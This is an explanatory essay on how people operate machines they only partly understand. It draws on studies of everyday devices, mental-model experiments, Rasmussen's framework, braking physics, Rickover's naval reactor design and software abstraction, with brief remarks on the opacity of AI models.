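# Running complex technology without full knowledge of how it works: nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers, everyday devices and AI

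## What it means not to understand a machine you operate

People routinely operate machines whose workings they know only in part. A driver does not need to know how fuel injection works, a passenger can ride a lift without thinking about its brakes, and several thousand sailors together run an aircraft carrier that none of them could run or explain alone. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have studied what makes such reliance safe and where it has failed. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question in a new form, because the companies that build large AI models can explain only part of what happens inside them. The US Navy teaches its reactor operators the physics, so its nuclear submarines are not an example of sailors running a reactor they do not understand, although nuclear submarines are often cited as one.

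### Bucciarelli's telephone

In *Designing Engineers* (1994), Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questions what "knowing how it works" means and asks, "Does anyone know how their telephone works?" Surfing Complexity's *active knowledge* (2023), a post on a software engineer's blog, reproduces the passage. At a conference on technological literacy, a sociologist had reported from a questionnaire that fewer than 20 percent of people know how their telephone works. Bucciarelli grew anxious about which group he belonged to. He could dial a number and picture a diaphragm vibrating with the voice and moving a coil in a magnetic field. But he wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network chose a route for a long-distance call, how its algorithms suppressed echo, how competing companies shared the same lines, or what the repair crew did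 at the top of the pole.

He concluded that no single person does, as Newberry (2007), in *Engineers and Technological Literacy*, recounts. Bucciarelli then settled for a practical definition, on which people know how the telephone works if they can put it to their own purposes and respond to what it does. That works well for telephones, where the penalty for a mistake is usually a wrong number. It is less comfortable for a reactor, because the operator's responses then have to cover whatever the machine might do on a bad night. So it helps to take the phrase apart. Knowing how a machine works can mean at least four things, and a car's anti-lock brakes illustrate all of them:

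- how to use it (press the pedal hard and keep pressing);
- how it behaves at its limits (on loose gravel or deep snow the car may take longer to stop);
- what happens inside it (sensors detect a wheel that is about to lock, and valves release and restore the brake pressure many times a second);
- why its designers built it that way (a car with locked front wheels will not steer).

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Newberry, a mechanical engineer, can explain most of a car's systems in theoretical detail but still puts "blind faith" in the mechanic when his own car breaks down. Many drivers have a good feel for gravel but don't know that the sensors exist. *Types of Knowledge in Technology*, a survey of the subject, likewise lists some knowledge for engineers that it doesn't list for users, and vice versa. Engineers know scientific theory, technical standards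 and how to turn a client's wishes into specifications. Users know what the device is for, which actions make it work and sometimes how to repair it.

In *Technological Understanding* (2025), the philosophers De Jong and De Haro define understanding a technology as the ability to use an artefact to achieve a practical aim, which includes anticipating what the artefact will do in a given setting. Designing an artefact to achieve that aim takes a more specific understanding, which draws on knowledge of the physical phenomena involved. They build on Henk de Regt's account of science, in which a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Applied to machines, this standard means that an operator understands a machine well enough to run it if they can say roughly what it will do when conditions change. An examiner can test this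 by asking "what if?" questions, and an operator can pass without being able to design any of the machine's parts.

### Some terms

An *operator* runs a machine in real time, as a bus driver does. A *designer*, such as the engineer who laid out the bus's brakes, decides what the machine will consist of and how it should behave. The machine's *internals* are the parts and processes that a user does not normally see or handle. The *interface* lies between the operator and the internals, and consists of the controls, the displays and the behaviour that the maker has promised. A microwave oven's interface is the keypad, the timer and the maker's claim that two minutes at full power will heat a bowl of soup.

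An *abstraction layer* is a level of description that lets someone use what lies below it by knowing what it does but not how it does it. Someone who types a web address relies on a stack of these layers. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* lists some, from the signal that the Enter key sends to the operating system, through the radio encoding of the Wi-Fi link, down to the transistors on the chip. When Brendan Gregg interviewed engineers at Netflix, he would ask about deeper and deeper levels until the candidate ran out of answers. He assumed that nobody understood the system all the way down, and he wanted to see whether the candidate would admit not knowing or bluff.

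Engineers create these layers on purpose. Newberry quotes a rule of thumb from engineering design, which is to choose components with "low external complexity and high internal complexity". Such a component does a great deal internally but has a simple interface, so another engineer can build it into something larger without opening it. The drawback, Newberry observes, is that the other engineer never has to learn what is inside.

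A *mental model* is a person's picture of how a machine behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. A hotel guest who knows that the shower's hot water takes ten seconds to arrive will turn the tap once and wait, while a guest who doesn't know keeps turning it and gets scalded. A mental model can leave out nearly everything about a machine and still be useful. It can even be false. According to Surfing Complexity, many software developers have a fundamentally wrong picture of the processor that runs their programs, yet much of their software works. The error matters when the machine enters a condition where the false model leads to a different prediction than a true one would.

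*Operating limits* are therefore important. They are the range of conditions within which tests or experience have shown that a machine works as promised. A lift, for example, has a plate that reads "8 persons, 630 kg". Engineers use their knowledge of the cable to set that limit, and passengers can obey it without knowing anything about the cable.

### Three situations of not knowing

Knowing who understands a machine is more useful than knowing that a particular person does not. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its relevant elements at that time. By that standard, almost every machine, including Bucciarelli's telephone, is opaque to almost everybody. Three situations need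 separate treatment.

In the most familiar case, an *expert elsewhere* has the knowledge the operator lacks. The driver does not know what the engine is doing, but a mechanic or the manufacturer does. Müller's "shallow opacity" is another version of this, as when a bank refuses someone a credit card on a computer's recommendation and gives no reasons, although it could find them out. In both cases the knowledge exists in one place, and the person lacks only access to it. The driver could learn about the engine from any decent manual, while the bank's customer depends on the bank's willingness to explain.

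In other cases the knowledge is complete, or nearly so, but spread over many people. This is true of a telephone network and of an aircraft carrier's flight deck, where each team knows its own job and something of its neighbours'. One reader of Surfing Complexity recalled working in 1977 on the DMS-100, an early all-digital telephone switch. The programmers had hoped to capture a century of telephone engineering in a few simple layers, but failed. Their employer lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day they went to his office to ask what happened next when one piece of old equipment sent a particular series of signals to another, and he answered from memory or from his binders.

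The technology strategist Simon Wardley, commenting on the same post, said this arrangement holds together because an executive who never reads the company's software depends on a chain of people who do. The executive has delegated attention, but someone along the chain still understands the software, and others can in principle recover that understanding. Wardley concedes that organisations often find this hard. If George retires and someone throws out the binders, ignorance about part of the network changes from the second kind to a worse one.

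In the worse case, nobody knows how the thing works. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials support their use, although no one has established how they act. Much of what happens inside a large AI model is also not understood. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Given the example of drugs, "unprecedented" seems too strong. Researchers also have some knowledge of what happens inside these models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, as hard to understand, but reports that research tools have revealed a great deal about them.

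Müller also distinguishes "standard" opacity, in which the expert analysts do not know what the system does, from "deep" opacity, in which they could not find out even with their best efforts. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw a related line between systems that are opaque in practice, to particular people, and systems that are opaque in principle, to everyone. They leave aside rule-based programs and some small trained models, which people can follow, so calling a system "AI" does not establish that it is opaque. Their opacity in practice includes cases where an expert has all the training needed to understand a model but is unable to work through its many connections, or finds that the developer has replaced the model before the review is finished. For anyone deciding whether to rely on the system, this is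 closer to nobody understanding it than to an expert elsewhere understanding it, because no one can supply the explanation in time.

The three situations differ most when something goes wrong. A driver who hears a strange noise under the bonnet rings a garage. The managers of a failing telephone network have to work out which specialists they need and bring them together. When nobody knows how the machine works, people must rely on what they can observe from outside, past records and new research. A single machine can present all three situations, depending on the question. An AI developer's staff can tell a customer which computers the model runs on. Knowledge of how they trained it is probably spread over several teams, and none of them may be able to explain why it gave a particular answer.

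### How a pressurised-water reactor works

US nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers use pressurised-water reactors, as do about two-thirds of American nuclear power plants. Heat comes from the *core*, where uranium atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. *Control rods* absorb neutrons, so inserting them slows the reaction. Pumps push water through the core and around a closed circuit, the *primary coolant loop*, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A tank attached to the loop, the *pressuriser*, holds water and steam and regulates that pressure. In the *steam generator*, the hot primary water flows through metal tubes and boils the water around them, which belongs to a separate secondary loop. The steam spins a *turbine* to make electricity or turn a ship's propeller, then condenses and returns to the steam generator as water. A *scram*, or reactor trip, is a sudden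 shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods. It ends the chain reaction, but radioactive products in the fuel continue to decay and produce heat, so the core still needs cooling.

That is enough to follow an accident report, though not to run a plant. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, counts roughly one hundred support systems behind the two loops. There is something to learn about the pressuriser alone in each of the four senses. To use it, an operator needs to know that electric heaters raise the pressure and a spray of cooler water lowers it. Its limits matter too: if the spray cannot hold back a rise, relief valves open and then safety valves, and if the pressure falls too far, the protection system shuts the reactor down. Inside the tank, the spray lowers the pressure by condensing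 steam, which fills about six times as much space as the same mass of water at these pressures. When the coolant warms, it expands into the tank and squeezes the steam, so a change in temperature causes a change in pressure. The designers put the steam there because liquid water barely compresses, so small changes in temperature would cause violent swings in pressure in a completely full loop.

### What the submarine's operators know

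Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *History* credits Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the nuclear fleet, with the rule that operators must know more than what to do in a given situation and that "they must understand why". The command says its teaching is based on chemistry, physics, thermodynamics and the characteristics of the plant. These are the Navy's statements of its own aims, and they do not measure what a tired sailor remembers. They do show that the Navy teaches its reactor operators more than which switches to throw.

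The Navy doesn't expect those people to know everything either. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the organisation responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, builds plants for trained crews to run and maintain "without onboard scientists and engineers". The scientists and engineers work ashore, where two research laboratories together employ nearly 8,000 people and a headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions about design, operation and maintenance. An operator can therefore explain why pressure rises when the coolant warms without knowing how the laboratory calculated the shape of the fuel. A cook on the same submarine may know neither, but can ask the operator about the pressure.

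## Deciding how much a user or operator needs to know

Someone has to decide how much each member of a submarine's crew should learn, since the sailor at the reactor controls must understand the pressuriser but the cook need not. Everyday machines are a good starting point for that decision, because millions of people use them with almost no training and psychologists have measured what those people know.

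### Zips, toilets and bicycles

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood 48 items, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. A later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated every item. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

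One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. People who rate their understanding of a zip may be answering the easier question of whether they can do one up.

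The fall in ratings is an imperfect measure of ignorance, though. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three studies that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, so it is safer to test people's knowledge directly.

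*The science of cycology* (2006), by Rebecca Lawson, tested how well people understood bicycles. Lawson gave 81 people, mostly students and parents at a university open day, an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing frame, pedals and chain. Forty-four percent made at least one mistake that would have stopped the bicycle working properly. Many looped the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. When asked to choose the correct picture from a set of four, 40 percent chose a wrong one, so poor drawing was not the main cause of the mistakes. On average, participants rated their knowledge at 4.6 out of 7 before the test and still rated it at 4.5 afterwards.

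Nearly all the people in Lawson's experiments who seldom or never cycled had learned to ride, so riding evidently doesn't require remembering where the chain goes. Regular cyclists did much better, with 9 percent making a drawing error, and so did non-cyclists who had a real bicycle in front of them, at 16 percent. People don't need to remember many of a machine's details if they can look at it when they need to.

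An AI assistant makes looking things up even easier. According to the 2026 essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system for something they know, and this illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. This prediction comes from earlier research, not from an experiment on people using AI. As a precaution, examiners could take the assistant away during an operator's exam unless the operator will also have it in an emergency.

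### A wrong theory that heats the house

A rider who doesn't understand a bicycle chain comes to little harm, but a false belief about a machine could be worse because people act on it. The home thermostat is a useful case. Kempton studied it in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), using interviews with Michigan residents and automatic records of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses.

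Kempton found that people held two theories of how a home thermostat works. In the *feedback theory*, which is roughly right, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the *valve theory*, the dial controls how fast heat comes out, as a tap controls water. One man, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared it to a car's gas pedal. From his own interviews and two small surveys, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held at least part of the valve theory.

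The valve theory is wrong about the furnaces in question, which run at a single rate. Yet much of what it leads people to do is sensible:

- They turn the dial up in cold weather, which helps because draughty rooms at the edge of the house do get colder.
- They turn it well up when they come home to a cold house. The air reaches the normal temperature no sooner, but the walls and furniture are still cold at that point, so a person feels more comfortable if the air is briefly warmer than usual.
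- They turn it down at night to save fuel. This does save fuel, although the reason is that a cooler house loses less heat.

The husband of one of the women Kempton interviewed had the more accurate theory of the thermostat but drew the wrong conclusion from it. He believed that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to work to warm the house up again. He understood that the thermostat was a switch but had no theory of how a house loses heat. His slightly better knowledge of the internals left him worse at running the system than a neighbour who thought the thermostat worked like a tap.

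People who hold the valve theory do tend to keep adjusting the dial, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever the household was awake. Kempton thought the valve theory explained this, but he couldn't interview the family and acknowledged that they might have been arguing about the temperature. Being wrong about the thermostat only raised the bill, so this example doesn't justify relying on false theories where a mistake can injure someone.

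### Learning a control panel by rote or with a model

Kempton's husband and wife differed in many ways besides their theories, but an experiment can isolate the effect of knowing how a device works inside. Kieras and Bovair (1983) ran one with funding from the US Navy's research office and reported it in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. They built a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Participants learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

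Forty people took part. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned a fictional account of what was inside the box, which Kieras and Bovair borrowed from *Star Trek*. In this account, the panel fired a starship's phasers. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators. The selector chose one accumulator, and a button discharged it into the phaser bank. One light showed whether the booster was working and another showed whether the main accumulator was working, but the secondary accumulator had no light. The lesson did not explain how any of these components worked.

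| | Rote group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Short cuts taken after a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

The short cuts are the most interesting result. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put useless steps into some of the malfunction procedures. For instance, if the booster's light stays dark, no energy can reach the phasers, so pressing anything else is pointless. The people with the model could see this, while most of the rote group continued to the end of the list.

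Learning the model took 1,141 seconds, about 19 minutes, and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. A trainer who cared only about getting people through the first session would have done better to skip it. About 80 percent of the model group also made a mistake that the diagram should have ruled out, compared with 90 percent of the rote group. When the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire, they tried switching to the other accumulator, even though the fault had to be in the phaser bank. The model group also sometimes decided that the device could not work and reported a breakdown without pressing the firing button. This made up 28 percent of their errors, compared with 5 percent of the rote group's.

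In a second experiment, ten people worked out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the model took an average of 7.4 actions to find a first working sequence, which needed at least seven. Four of the five without it found a shorter sequence that needed only five actions, but they took an average of 26 to find it. They worked from left to right or tried every combination, and some suspected the experimenter of tricking them. In the first round of malfunctions, they averaged 23 actions per problem, compared with nine for the model group. By the third round, they averaged eight and had caught up.

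People eventually learned to run the panel about as well by trial and error, because the panel was harmless and they could press the wrong button as often as they liked. On a machine that can be damaged or can hurt someone, a trainer wants to prevent the extra actions people took in the early rounds.

Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model of a device helps only if it lets the user infer what to do, so it can be very superficial. It adds little when the device is simple or the user has practised the procedures thoroughly, which is why telephone users can ignore the exchange. It is useful when someone must learn an unfamiliar device, find a fault, keep a damaged machine running or reconstruct a half-forgotten procedure. Kieras added in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that people didn't need to know the system's overall function or the general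 principles behind it.

The phaser story was also false. A laboratory computer controlled the lights, and there was no booster or accumulator. The story worked because it was right about which switch affected which light, much as the valve theory is right that a higher setting burns more fuel. But whether operators need to know a general principle depends on the machine. In a pressurised-water reactor, knowing that warm water expands lets an operator infer why the pressure is rising, so by Kieras and Bovair's standard that principle belongs in the training.

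### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen explained why understanding matters in some situations and hardly at all in others. He worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, where he designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His widely used framework, presented in *Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols* (1983), separates human performance into three levels.

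*Skill-based* behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as when an experienced driver keeps a car in its lane. In *rule-based* behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, as when a driver sees the oil warning light, pulls over and stops the engine. *Knowledge-based* behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person has to work out what is happening from a mental model and choose an action that serves the goal.

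Only the knowledge-based level depends directly on understanding the internals. A driver can respond to the oil warning light for years without knowing what oil does. But if the light flickers only on sharp left-hand bends, the handbook may not cover it, and it helps to know that when the oil is low, it can slosh to one side and leave the pump drawing in air.

Knowledge of the internals can also help protect against errors at the rule-based level below. Johnson's *Rasmussen*, a set of notes on the framework, lists the typical errors there as misjudging the situation, applying the wrong rule and misremembering the right one. An operator with a sound model of the system has some chance of noticing that a rule hasn't produced the expected result. But work at the knowledge-based level typically fails when the operator's knowledge is incomplete or incorrect, or when there is too much to do at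 once. Reasoning from a model is slow, and people are likely to need it when several things have already gone wrong.

Sensible trainers don't want operators to reason everything out from first principles. In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, Rasmussen and Vicente argue that designers should support all three levels (skills, rules and knowledge) without forcing users to a higher level than the task demands.

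### Braking distance

A user may need very little theory, but some of it can be essential. A driver, for example, doesn't need to know how the engine works, but one who assumes that doubling a car's speed doubles its braking distance will eventually be in trouble, because the distance quadruples.

Doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance, if the road and tyres allow the same deceleration at both speeds. A car of mass m travelling at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². The brakes must remove that energy by applying a force F over a distance d, so Fd = ½mv². The deceleration a is F/m, so d = v²/2a.

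Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces the UK Highway Code's typical distances, which fit this formula with a deceleration of about 6.5 metres per second squared. The last column gives the distance a car covers in two seconds, which is the gap British drivers learn to leave behind the car in front. That column is not from the Code's table.

| Speed | Thinking | Braking | Total | Two-second gap |
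|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 6 m | 6 m | 12 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 9 m | 14 m | 23 m | 27 m |
| 40 mph | 12 m | 24 m | 36 m | 36 m |
| 50 mph | 15 m | 38 m | 53 m | 45 m |
| 60 mph | 18 m | 55 m | 73 m | 54 m |
| 70 mph | 21 m | 75 m | 96 m | 63 m |

The square law has a worse consequence than the table suggests. Suppose two drivers brake at the same place, one from 30 mph and the other from 60. Where the first car stops, the second is still going about 52 mph, because it has lost only a quarter of its energy.

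Drivers don't need to memorise the figures, and few seem to. In the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), more than 10,000 drivers estimated the thinking distance at 20 mph. Their average answer was 19 metres, while the Code gives six. The AA found that drivers still follow too closely despite these overestimates, and that a third don't know or ignore the two-second rule. The Code's own thinking distances are probably too short, because they assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds. The road safety charity Brake's *stopping distances* cites a review that the research organisation TRL did for the charity, which put the average at 1.5 seconds.

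The two-second rule is a good substitute for the physics most of the time. If the car in front brakes normally, it also needs room to stop, so the gap mainly has to cover the following driver's reaction time. For a stationary obstacle, a two-second gap is too short above about 40 mph, because it is less than the total stopping distance. A driver who comes round a bend at 60 mph to find a fallen tree 54 metres ahead will hit it. Rule 126 of *The Official Highway Code* covers this case by requiring drivers to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. A driver who knows the square law can see why they need both rules, and why slowing by 10 mph shortens the stopping distance more at 70 than at 30.

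### A test for what to teach

These cases suggest that trainers should teach a fact about a machine if an operator who lacks it would do the wrong thing in a situation they may face before someone better informed can help. An ordinary driver doesn't need to understand fuel injection, because they would steer to the side of the road and ring for help whether the engine had died from a blocked injector or a broken fuel pump. Drivers do need to know the square law. Those who drive in mountains also need to know that brakes turn motion into heat and grip less well when they get too hot. From that they can infer the need to go down a long hill in a low gear.

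By this test, a user or operator needs to know four things: the machine's limits, the signs that it is failing, the safe response and whom to call. A household with a gas boiler can get by for decades on the valve theory, but to stay safe it needs to know that the boiler must have an unblocked flue, that a carbon monoxide alarm or headaches that clear up outdoors may mean a leak of poisonous gas, that everyone should then go outside, and which emergency number to call. Understanding how a thermostat works is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing these things.

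Operators need to know more when a wrong action can do more harm and when help takes longer to arrive. A driver can usually stop and wait for help, but a submerged submarine's crew may have to deal with a fault by themselves, which is a good reason to teach them reactor theory.

Trainers can apply the test only to situations they have thought of. For a dangerous machine, it is sensible to teach somewhat more than the test requires, so that operators have something to reason from when no rule covers the situation. But most of Kieras and Bovair's model group switched accumulators for no reason, even though they had a correct diagram. Trainers therefore need to check that people can use what they have learned. Asking people whether they understand is a poor check, as the zip and bicycle examples show. It is better to ask them "What if?" questions about faults they haven't met before.

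## Designing a machine that its operators can run safely

A machine's design determines much of what its operators have to learn. If a reactor's power runs away unless somebody moves a control rod within five seconds, every operator has to know which rod to move, how far and why, but if the power settles by itself, the operator has time to look at the gauges and think. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) told a congressional subcommittee how he designed submarine reactors to be forgiving in this way. He testified eight weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when he was responsible for 153 reactors.

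Rickover was describing his own programme, and he warned the subcommittee against copying it piecemeal. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of just one procedure, for identifying faulty equipment. Rickover said the procedure didn't solve the admiral's problem.

### Margins, worst cases and spares

Rickover wanted wide margins in almost every part of the plant to allow for unforeseen effects. He thought they had to be there from the start, because if the basic design leaves too little margin, engineers compensate by adding complications that make the plant less reliable. Naval reactors also need wide margins because they must withstand far greater shocks than the earthquakes civilian plants are designed for, and because a ship has no electricity grid to take over if its reactor stops.

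Margins add weight, take up space and cost money. People often pressed Rickover to cut the radiation shielding. He answered that removing 100 tons from a typical submarine would make the ship only 2 percent lighter and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. The example favors his case because the shielding provides so much protection for 2 percent of the ship's weight. But adding that much weight for each of ten systems would make the ship much heavier. Rickover knew this. In a 1953 memo that Power Magazine reproduces, he described practical reactors as late, very expensive, large, heavy and complicated, and contrasted them with the cheap, light ones that exist only on paper.

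Rickover also designed for the "worst credible set of circumstances" rather than for average or probable conditions. Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* gives an example from the training of the programme's headquarters engineers, who had to design a reactor that would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core. The other rods therefore needed extra capacity to absorb neutrons, which they would almost never use. Someone also has to decide which circumstances are credible, and that decision could be wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an advisory committee independently reviewed the safety of Rickover's ships, which gave outsiders a chance to question such decisions.

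*Redundancy* means providing spares, so that the failure of one component neither damages the reactor nor shuts the plant down. To add a second pump, for example, the Navy has to buy it, find room for it in a crowded hull and maintain it, and the crew has one more thing to learn. The second pump doesn't help if both pumps depend on the same power supply and that supply fails.

### Water, sodium and the prototype

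Rickover cooled his reactors with very pure ordinary water. Industry had used water for so long that engineers knew its properties well, and the radioactivity it acquires in a reactor fades quickly. The drawback is the high pressure. According to Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water*, his team accepted it because engineers already had well-developed codes for pressure vessels from steam and chemical plants.

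The Navy's second nuclear submarine, USS *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium instead of water as its reactor coolant, and *Seawolf Tries Sodium* (Davis, 2017) describes the results. The sodium pumps had no moving parts and needed only a quarter of the pumping power, so choosing water meant giving up an advantage. But sodium reacts violently with water, which was on the other side of the steam generators' tubes, and the plant leaked. Finding and repairing one small leak in 1956 took three months of round-the-clock work. Plugging tubes and bypassing some of the equipment left the submarine with about 90 percent of its speed.

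Sodium also made repairs harder. Rickover told Congress in 1957 that sodium became 30,000 times as radioactive as water, with a half-life of 14.7 hours compared with about 8 seconds for water. Water's radioactivity therefore falls to a hundredth of its starting level in under a minute, while sodium's takes about four days. A crew at sea might not be able to wait that long before entering the reactor compartment. Rickover called sodium "too dangerous for a ship", and the Navy replaced *Seawolf*'s reactor with a water-cooled one.

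Another of Rickover's rules was to build a prototype on land and test it before the ship's own plant ran. Engineers usually built smaller plants before a full-scale one, as Idaho National Laboratory explains, but Rickover wanted to save time. For USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, he went straight to a full-scale prototype in the Idaho desert. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* notes that he did so against prevailing opinion, and that a pilot model would have been much cheaper.

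The prototype sat inside two hull sections the same size as the submarine's. During a simulated 96-hour Atlantic crossing, first a condenser tube and then a steam generator leaked. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the engineers argued over whether to shut down, decided that the leaks endangered nobody and carried on. It was much better to have that argument on land than at sea. This approach required building an entire submarine power plant that never went to sea, although the Navy did use its prototypes to train crews.

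A prototype can also reveal a fault too late for designers to change the ship. The steam generators in *Seawolf*'s prototype plant in New York State began leaking in July 1955, the month the shipyard launched the submarine. The yard installed the duplicate plant that December, and after fuelling in April 1956 it leaked in the same places.

### How the reactor follows the demand for steam

Rickover wanted a plant that could withstand expected disturbances without immediate action from the operator. In a water-cooled reactor, much of this stability comes from water expanding as it warms.

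A chain reaction is steady when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the one before. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, calls the ratio of each generation to the previous one *k* and defines *reactivity* as (k − 1)/k. At steady power, k is 1 and reactivity is zero. Positive reactivity makes the power rise, and negative reactivity makes it fall. Reactivity values are small, so engineers measure them in hundred-thousandths, called *pcm*. A reactivity of 60 pcm is 0.0006, which means each generation is about 0.06 percent larger than the last.

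Water affects reactivity because it slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are better at splitting uranium-235. As NRC's *Moderator temperature coefficient of reactivity* explains, warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so reactivity falls. The *temperature coefficient* is the change in reactivity for each degree of warming. Suppose it is −20 pcm per degree Celsius, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from a naval reactor, and the captain orders more speed:

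1. The crew opens the throttle and the turbines take more steam.
2. Making that steam draws more heat from the primary water, which returns to the core 3 degrees cooler.
3. Reactivity changes by −20 × −3 = +60 pcm, so the power starts to rise.
4. The extra power warms the water. When it has regained one degree, 40 pcm are left, and after two degrees, 20.
5. When the water is back at its original temperature, reactivity is zero again and the power settles at the higher level that the turbines need.

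Nobody has moved a control rod. If the crew closes the throttle, the water warms up and the power falls in the same way.

This calculation leaves out the effect of the fuel's temperature. As fuel heats up, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting, which also lowers reactivity. If the hotter fuel lowers reactivity by 20 pcm at the new power, the water settles one degree below its original temperature, where it adds 20 pcm to compensate. The fuel effect is especially valuable in a sudden power surge, because the fuel warms at once, while heat takes several seconds to reach the water.

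Stability also requires somewhat more fuel. DOE explains that designers get a negative coefficient by giving the core less water for its fuel than would maximise k. They then need the extra fuel to keep the reaction going. With too much water, warming would raise reactivity, and the power and temperature would drive each other up. Boiling in the cooling channels had a similar effect at Chernobyl. Civilian plants often dissolve boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the water. They have to limit the amount because the water carries boron out of the core when it expands, which raises reactivity.

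A negative coefficient can also cause an unwanted rise in power. If a steam pipe burst and cooled the water by 30 degrees, the same coefficient would add 600 pcm of reactivity, which the control rods would have to overcome, perhaps with one of them stuck.

Because the plant was stable, Rickover could keep its systems simple and rely mainly on direct control by operators, with as little automatic control as possible. An operator who sees a gauge needle move then has fewer hidden causes to consider. This approach needs qualified operators on watch at all hours, and Rickover required them to train for a year before joining their first nuclear ship.

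### Hiding the machine behind buttons

Lift makers expect much less of passengers, who get a row of buttons and no gauges. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), a computer science paper, calls the principle behind this kind of design *information hiding*. Each module of a program should hide one design decision from the rest of the program, and its interface should reveal as little as possible about how the module works.

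Parnas's example was a program that takes lines of text, rotates the words in each line and lists all the results alphabetically. The line "Check the valve" also produces "the valve Check" and "valve Check the". He first divided the program into modules by stage, such as reading, rotating, sorting and printing. Every module then depended on how the computer stored the text, so changing the storage format meant changing all of them.

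In his second version, a single module stored the text. The other modules got characters from it by position, such as the third character of the second word in line five, so only the storage module had to change if the storage format did. Parnas thought people could understand this version one module at a time, though he called that a subjective judgement. He also warned that all the requests between modules could make the program much slower unless programmers had special tools.

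Parnas wanted to help programmers change software, but hiding a design decision can also help a machine's users. If a building's owner replaces a lift's motor, passengers still press 4 for the fourth floor. They don't need to know about the safety brake either. If the car descends too fast, a device called a governor trips the brake, which clamps the car to its guide rails.

### When the abstraction leaks

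In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the software developer Joel Spolsky argued that such hiding never quite succeeds: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, which computers use to send web pages and email reliably over the internet. TCP relies on a lower layer, IP, which may lose messages, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP hides this by checking what arrives, putting it in order and having missing pieces sent again. But resending can't help if the network cable is cut. If the network is overloaded, everything arrives slowly, and someone who knows only that TCP is supposed to deliver messages reliably can't tell why.

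Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because a programmer has to understand the lower layer to deal with the leak. Atwood's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes the objection that the law, though essentially true, is "overly dogmatic". For example, software for very large whole numbers gives the same answers however the processor multiplies.

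Spolsky's conclusion is hard for programmers to avoid, because repairing leaks is part of their job. Most users only need to know that something has leaked and what to do next. When a browser shows "no internet connection", the user knows enough to check the cable. Parnas's storage module did something similar for programmers. If a request from another module broke the rules, the storage module passed control to an error-handling routine, so the mistake did not go unnoticed.

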